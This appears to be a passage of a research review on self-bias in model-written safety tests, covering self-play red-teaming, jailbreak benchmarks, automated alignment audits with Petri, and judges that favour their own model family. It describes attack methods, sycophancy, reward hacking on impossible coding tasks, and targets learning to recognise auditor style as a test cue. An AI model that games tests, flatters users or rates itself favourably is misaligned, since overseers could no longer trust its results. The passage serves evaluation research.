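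Several of these effects can occur at once, so a self-test score can be higher or lower than the score from an independent test. Perel (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models*, found the same average success rate for self-written and cross-written attacks, but the study is too small to establish whether self-testing raises or lowers scores.

### Self-play in safety training

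Since 2025, several groups have trained a model by having it play both attacker and defender. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) start from 26,000 requests, half of them harmless. The model first rewrites a request, disguising a harmful one or making a harmless one look suspicious. It then answers the rewritten request without seeing the reasoning that produced the rewrite. A separate classifier labels the result, and the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. The harmless requests stop the defender from winning by refusing everything.

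Liu and colleagues prove that if this game reaches an equilibrium, where neither role could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the defender's response to every prompt is safe according to the model that assigns the rewards. They acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is difficult to reach in practice.

The attacker succeeded less and less often during training. This could mean that the defender became more robust or that the attacker became weaker, especially since both roles share the same parameters and every update can change both. The researchers therefore also tested the trained models on prompts and attacks from other sources. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model.

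| Outside test | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts | 74% | 37% |
| PAIR, which refines a prompt repeatedly | 22% | 11% |
| X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack | 76% | 66% |

These results are much better evidence of greater robustness than the attacker's decline, because the model being trained did not write the attacks.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model only as a defender, on a fixed set of attacks. During training, it quickly became almost perfect on those attacks and refused harmful requests more reliably than the self-play model did on its own attacks. But on WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time against the defender-only version of Qwen2.5-14B and 37.2% of the time against the self-play version. As with A and B, the model that looked safer on its own prompts did worse when both were tested on the same prompts.

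*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also trains one set of parameters for both roles. An external judge scores each response from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (a complete failure). *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) instead trains two separate models, arguing that sharing parameters can make attacks easier and less varied, and that the attacker may even learn to stop writing harmful prompts.

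Liu and colleagues' results address part of this objection. Their self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. A fairer test would compare self-play with two separate models that train against each other, since both models can also adapt.

### Failures that count whoever wrote the prompt

The main argument for self-testing is that a developer can find and fix a failure without knowing how difficult the prompt was. Perez and colleagues could usually set up a test for a new kind of failure in a few minutes. They had Gopher write 100,000 questions asking for phone numbers, and 3,206 replies from the chatbot being tested contained one. Some of the numbers were real, including the US suicide hotline, which the chatbot gave out in the wrong context, and a hospital's number, which it presented as its own.

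Other failures suggested possible fixes. The researchers traced an offensive joke about dyslexia to 546 copies in Gopher's training data, and a developer could remove those copies before training the next version. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 did not appear in an earlier dataset that people wrote to provoke chatbots. Self-testing therefore found problems that human testers had missed, though people still need to check the classifier's labels.

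Developers can also run these tests on a scale that outsiders can't easily match, because providers limit how many requests a customer can send. Self-play also takes only moderately more computing resources than training a defender alone. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it needed no more memory and took 44% to 48% longer.

A self-test that finds nothing is harder to interpret. When Perez and colleagues asked for home addresses, only one reply contained an address, apparently an invented one, and they concluded that the risk was low. That conclusion applies only to questions like the ones Gopher generated, because a model that writes better questions might have obtained real addresses from the same chatbot.

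A self-test score estimates how often a system resists attacks written by a copy of itself. This is useful if attackers are likely to use the same model, for example because anyone can download it. But A's 88% and B's 50% measure resistance to two different attackers. A developer that has already run a self-test can make it more useful by testing other systems on the whole set of prompts, including those its own model handled safely, and testing its model on the prompts those systems generated.

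## Measured bias in model-generated tests, and its remedies

In 2025, two research groups found that models usually do better on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups used ordinary tasks rather than harmful requests. The evidence on safety comes from a few automated audits designed to answer other questions.

### Three translators that rank themselves first

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (September 2025, later revised), Xu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 on translation. Each model wrote 200 texts for each language direction, following instructions about topic, length and style, and all three translated every text. The main results cover translation into English from Bemba, Luo, Kurdish and Aymara. They chose languages with little training data because the three models translate common languages almost perfectly, which leaves little room for bias to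 show.

In the full version of the experiment, the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations from 1 to 6. The researchers turned the grades for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, and averaged the ranks.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

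Each model comes first on its own test. Claude comes last on both of the others. (The averages are well below 2, presumably because tied translations share the better rank.)

Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on its peers' tests. For Claude this is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782) / 2, or −0.550. A negative value means the model ranks better on its own test than on its peers' tests.

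To separate writing from judging, the researchers also scored the translations with MetricX-QE, an automatic metric independent of the three models. In another version, the models judged translations of texts written by people. The table shows the average self-bias in each version.

| The model's role | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judges, with human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
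| Writes the texts and judges | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

The researchers conclude that the two biases compound. All three models show more bias when they both write and judge the texts than when they only write them. But only Claude shows more bias in the combined role than when judging human-written texts, and the researchers caution against comparing those two results directly because the texts differ.

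A test that is harder for every model leaves the ranks unchanged, so this measure reflects self-effects and not the writer's strength. But it also includes the peers' biases. Suppose that models X, Y and Z are equally good and never tie, so a fair test gives each an average rank of 2. X and Y always put themselves first, which leaves Z with an average rank of 2.5 on their tests. Z judges fairly and gives itself an average rank of 2. Its self-bias is then −0.5, although it doesn't favour itself.

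### Why a model's own texts suit it

One cause of the bias is that a model can avoid material that is hard for it. In the main experiment, each model wrote texts together with reference translations, which could steer it toward texts it can translate. When Gemini wrote Bemba texts without translations, its error score on them was 8.49, compared with 2.73 when it wrote both. Claude's scores were 4.07 and 3.89. Text quality may explain part of Gemini's difference, because many of the texts it wrote without translations were badly broken.

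Asking for texts alone did not remove the bias. On the Bemba tests, Gemini's self-bias shrank from −0.591 to −0.515, but GPT's grew from −0.202 to −0.253 and Claude's from −0.617 to −0.763.

The researchers attribute the remaining bias to each model's style. They measured how many short character sequences each text shared with the five most similar texts from each model. Gemini's Bemba texts scored 35.8 for similarity to one another and about 32 to 33 for similarity to the other models' texts, even though every text had its own topic. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT's got stuck repeating the same words, while none of Claude's did. When the models translated 89 of Gemini's repetitive texts, Gemini removed the repetition in 12, GPT in 8 and Claude in 5, a difference too small to explain much of the bias.

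If repetitive style causes bias, more varied texts should reduce it. From each model's 200 texts, the researchers selected the 50 most similar, the 50 least similar and 50 at random, then scored the translations with the independent metric.

| Texts | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most alike | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Least alike | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |

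More varied texts reduced the bias for all three models. The paper calls the effect on Claude more modest, but Claude's figure changed the most. Compared with random texts, the most varied texts improved Gemini's and GPT's figures by only about 0.04. To get the most varied texts, the tester has to generate four times as many as the test will use. When the models also judged, these texts reduced Gemini's bias from −0.342 to −0.250 but made almost no difference for Claude or GPT.

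The bias was much smaller when the models wrote in English. For translation out of English, it ranged from −0.15 to 0.14. On open-ended chat questions in English, it was −0.018 for Gemini, 0.005 for Claude and −0.205 for GPT. GPT's figure probably overstates how much it favours itself, because Gemini and Claude also ranked better on its test than on the others, by 0.122 and 0.107. A judge that produces more ties would have this effect, so only about 0.09 of the 0.205 looks like self-preference.

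### Seven question writers and their answer keys

In *SILENCER*, released in May 2025, Yuan and colleagues measured self-bias by comparing model-written tests with human-written ones. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote tests. For each test, the researchers divided a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own test minus its ratio on a human-written test of the same subject.

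Suppose a model scores 60% on its own test, where the reference models average 50%, and 66% on the human test, where they average 60%. Its scores are 1.2 and 1.1 times the reference averages, so its self-bias is the difference, 0.1. In the study, self-bias averaged 0.103 on mathematics and 0.058 on language understanding.

The ratio doesn't fully correct for difficulty. Model B's score divided by model A's is 1.08 on the easy set E (95% and 88%) and 1.86 on the hard set H (50% and 27%), although B's lead in robustness is the same on both. A strong model's test could therefore appear biased in that model's favour just because the test is hard. Averaging over tests written by strong and weak models should cancel much of this error, but the figures for individual models are less reliable.

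Yuan and colleagues tested three possible causes separately:

- For style, each model reworded the questions of the human-written test.
- For subject matter, another model, o3-mini, reworded and answered each writer's own questions, standing in for a person.
- For wrong answers in the key, each writer supplied the answers to human-written questions.

Wrong answers in the answer key accounted for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. Subject matter accounted for 18% and 11%, and style for 15% and 9%. A model that makes a mistake in the key tends to repeat it when it takes the test, so it gets credit for the wrong answer. For example, a model that picks option A on a two-option question 80% of the time agrees with its own key 68% of the time, while a model that picks A 20% of the time agrees with the first model's key 32% of the time.

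The remedy has a step for each cause. The models that write the tests combine their lists of topics, reword one another's questions, and revise their answer keys after seeing the other models' answers. The method then pools the tests, giving more weight to writers whose results agree with the pool as a whole. The table gives the results for mathematics, with a 16-model reference group. The last column is the correlation between models' scores on the generated test and on the human-written one.

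| Method | Self-bias | Agreement with human test |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| Shared topics only | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| Rewording only | 0.107 | 0.80 |
| Revised answer keys only | 0.111 | 0.83 |
| All three steps | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| All three steps, then equal pooling | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| All three steps, then weighted pooling | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Pooling produced most of the improvement. The three steps together removed 0.02 of self-bias, equal pooling removed a further 0.08, and the weights removed less than 0.01. The full method uses about 30% more tokens than the original.

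Some models did worse on most of the model-written tests than their results on the human test would suggest, so their measured bias was negative. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to leaks from the human test into the models' training data, which would inflate the baseline. A contamination check flagged two models on mathematics and four on language understanding. A leak is plausible, but the check is weak evidence of one, because it flags models that do better on the human test than their scores on generated tests predict, which is nearly the same gap that needs explaining.

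### Which causes apply to harmful requests

The largest cause of bias in Yuan and colleagues' study mostly disappears when a test contains only harmful requests, because a safe response is right for every prompt and the model writing the test supplies no answer key. The problem returns when the test also includes harmless requests and that model decides which are which. If it mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, it may label the request harmless, then comply when it takes the test and get credit for being helpful.

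The self-effect could be negative on safety prompts, because a red-team writer tries to make the target fail, whereas the translation models had reason to choose texts they could handle. Neither study's measure is meant to capture the other problem with self-tests, which is that the model writing the tests may be weak or reluctant.

Style probably matters less for English safety prompts than for translation from Bemba, but it could matter in multilingual safety tests. Judge self-preference seems the most likely to carry over to safety benchmarks, because it does not depend on who wrote the prompts.

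### Audits with different auditor models

Perel's comparison of self-written and cross-written attacks seems to be the only study designed to measure self-bias on harmful requests, and it was too small to settle the question. The closest other evidence comes from Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model invents a scenario from short instructions written by people and talks to the target, and a judge model scores the conversation. The auditor therefore controls the details and wording but not the whole test.

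Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) used five models as both auditors and judges: two Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and o4-mini. They audited 14 targets with 111 instructions. GPT-5 rated itself, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than the other judges did, but its ratings of the other targets were closer to theirs. Anthropic calls this slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own family.

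The results for auditors were less clear. GPT-5 seemed better than the other auditors at auditing Claude Sonnet models, but none was clearly best overall. Anthropic's written analysis mentions no effect of a model auditing itself, and the full breakdown appears only as a chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the target in about 10% of conversations and made at least one faulty tool call in about 30%, so differences between auditors partly reflect how well they can use the tool.

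*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison that can be used to roughly calculate a self-effect, although the study had a different purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audited Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 20 conversations per auditor-target pair. Three models from other families scored the behaviour from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). In the sycophancy test, the target faced pressure to support a bad code change. In the reward-hacking test, it had a chance to cheat on an impossible coding task.

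| Behaviour and auditor | DeepSeek's score | Grok's score |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.70 | 3.35 |
| Sycophancy, Grok 4.5 | 7.40 | 2.35 |
| Reward hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Reward hacking, Grok 4.5 | 3.85 | 4.78 |

On sycophancy, Grok did better than DeepSeek by 2.35 points when GPT was the auditor and by 5.05 when Grok audited itself. The 2.7-point increase (95% range roughly 1 to 4.4) is hard to explain by chance. Grok had a similar or larger advantage in two other versions of the test that gave the auditor extra material. On reward hacking, self-auditing shifted the comparison against Grok by 0.9 points, which could be chance, and the shift reversed direction in one of the other versions.

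The sycophancy result is suggestive, but a design with two auditors can't show that it comes from self-auditing. GPT might be unusually good at drawing sycophancy out of Grok, or Grok unusually good at drawing it out of DeepSeek. Making GPT a target as well would help, but Slater and colleagues left it out because they expected high costs and frequent refusals.

They also tested compliance with harmful instructions, the behaviour closest to what most safety benchmarks measure. But OpenAI's safeguards blocked GPT's attempts to audit this behaviour in the basic version, so the two auditors cannot be compared on it.

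The auditor's instructions and materials can matter more than whether it is testing itself. When Grok audited itself for reward hacking, its average score was 4.78 with no extra material, 1.32 when the auditor could browse a real codebase, and 9.07 when the auditor received a summary of a related benchmark and records of Grok's results on it. Slater and colleagues found that the summary alone produced most of this kind of increase.

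Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, used a Norwegian set of safety scenarios to check whether differences between targets outweigh the effects of the auditor, which writes the prompts, and the judge, which assesses the responses. According to Simula's documentation for *SimpleAudit*, the tool they used, the target explained about 52% of the variation in scores. When two targets were compared using the same auditor and judge, the judge's effect largely cancelled out, but the auditor's did not. This suggests that comparisons need at least as much care in choosing the auditor as in choosing the judge.

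### Scoring each model on other models' prompts

The most direct remedy is to exclude every result in which a model answers its own prompts, which removes the self-effect whatever its cause. For Xu and colleagues' results, this means using each test only to compare the two models that did not write it. GPT ranks slightly ahead of Claude on Gemini's test, Gemini ranks well ahead of Claude on GPT's test, and Gemini ranks slightly ahead of GPT on Claude's test. These comparisons give a consistent order of Gemini, GPT and Claude, but the two smaller gaps are only about 0.04 to 0.05 of a rank and could be due to chance.

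With three models, this discards a third of the results, and with ten models only a tenth. A developer also needs access to other models that will write harmful prompts, and many refuse.

Leaving out self-tests can make plain averages less fair, because each model then skips a different set of prompts. Suppose A wrote the easy set E, B wrote the hard set H, a third model, M, wrote prompts of difficulty 1, and there are no self-effects. On all three sets, A averages 55% and B averages 73%. Without their own prompts, A averages 38% and B averages 84%, because A has skipped the easiest set and B the hardest. The gap grows from 18 points to 46. Testers should estimate each writer's strength along with robustness, as in the cross-testing matrix, instead of averaging the remaining scores.

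Prompts written by GPT-5 may also suit related models such as GPT-5 mini. Testers could leave out results where the model that wrote the prompts and the model being tested are from the same family, but families are not always obvious from the names. Three of the seven models that wrote prompts for Yuan and colleagues were Qwen models or built on one: Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B.

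### Pooling several writers

Pooling prompts written by several models reduces the effect of each model's own prompts on its score. Suppose five models write equal numbers of prompts, and one of them is safe on 88% of its own and 73% of the others'. It scores 76% on the pool, 3 points above its score on the others' prompts. In Yuan and colleagues' study, the self-bias of an equally weighted pool fell from 0.031 with three writers to 0.008 with seven.

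If every writer in the pool has the same self-effect, their scores all rise about equally and their ranking hardly changes. But an equally robust model outside the pool would still score 73%, so pooling can put it at a disadvantage.

This could matter in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), where one Claude model and one GPT model audited all the targets. The judges were the same GPT model, Gemini 3 Pro and a different Claude model, Opus 4.5. If auditors favour their own family, Claude and GPT targets gain while Grok and Gemini targets do not. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results, but they may simply have behaved best. Anthropic reports averages over auditors and judges, so readers can't check whether auditors favoured their own family. Using two auditors and three judges required 362 conversations and 1,086 judgements per target, compared with 181 of each for a single auditor and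 judge.

Pooling cannot correct a bias that most of the writers share. *SILENCER*'s weights could reinforce it, because they favour writers whose results agree with the rest. If only one writer finds an attack that works on otherwise robust models, its results will disagree with the pool and its prompts will get less weight. Equal weights seem better for safety tests, especially since *SILENCER*'s weighting added so little in the original study.

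*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends choosing comparison models that differ in developer, design and training. It treats them as a reference for typical behaviour, not as a standard of correct behaviour. The same advice makes sense for choosing the models that write the tests.

### Human-written anchors

Prompts written by people can serve as anchors free of the models' writing habits. They also make it possible to measure how well each model writes difficult prompts. If a model is safe on 73% of the human-written prompts and 95% of the prompts it wrote itself, it finds its own prompts easier by about 2 in log-odds. Other models would have to answer both sets to show how much of that difference is a self-effect.

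Good red-team prompts are expensive to write and, like any other anchors, can leak into training data. If Yuan and colleagues are right about contamination, some models had an unfair advantage on the human-written tests used as the baseline. A human-written set can therefore introduce a new bias while removing the bias of model-generated tests.

Using human-written prompts does not remove a judge's bias. In Xu and colleagues' judge-only version, people wrote all the texts, and the models still ranked themselves better than their peers did by 0.30 to 0.44.

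Petri's method is a compromise in which people choose the scenarios and the auditor writes the messages. This keeps the auditor from avoiding whole subjects, but the messages still have the auditor's style. Anthropic found that Petri's auditors used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in ordinary chats, and "genuine" 183 times as often. A target could learn to recognise this style as a sign of a test.

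### A judge from another family

An outside judge removes a model's direct preference for its own responses. When Xu and colleagues replaced the models' own grades with the independent metric, average self-bias fell by about 80% for Claude, 50% for Gemini and 20% for GPT. These percentages are approximate because the metric and the models use different scales. The remaining bias comes from the texts, so changing the judge only partly corrects the bias when a model writes its own test.

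Some judges refuse to read harmful material. Slater and colleagues first chose Claude Sonnet 5 as their judge, but its refusals led them to switch to the panel of three open models. The panel's agreement was moderate, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Using three judges also triples the number of judgements.

A judge from another family can have its own weaknesses. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested adding a second judge to check the first, a Qwen model. A second judge from another family did better than one from the same family on three of four kinds of bias, but on sycophancy, adding GPT-4o lowered the score from 0.655 to 0.640. These experiments tested judging biases other than self-preference, but they show that independence alone does not make a judge reliable. Testers still need people to label some of each target's responses.

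### Publishing the whole matrix

Publishing every target's result on every writer's prompts lets other people find and correct bias, though it does not itself remove any. Xu and colleagues published their ranks for each translator and test, so readers can compare GPT and Claude on Gemini's test alone, which would be impossible with only each model's average. With enough models, readers can also check whether targets do unusually well on prompts written by their own model family, and leave those results out.

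If ten models each write 100 prompts, self-testing requires 1,000 responses and a full matrix requires 10,000. With three judges, the matrix requires 30,000 labels. A separate table for each judge would show whether any of them favours its own model family. Testers can limit the danger of releasing harmful prompts by publishing only the counts of safe and unsafe responses.

Readers also need to know how each writer was set up. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, part of Petri's documentation, calls the choice of model for each role the most important setting. But Grok's scores of 1.32 and 9.07 for reward hacking came from the same auditor, target and judges. A matrix labelled only with model names would not show why those scores differ. It also cannot reveal an attack that none of the writers tried.
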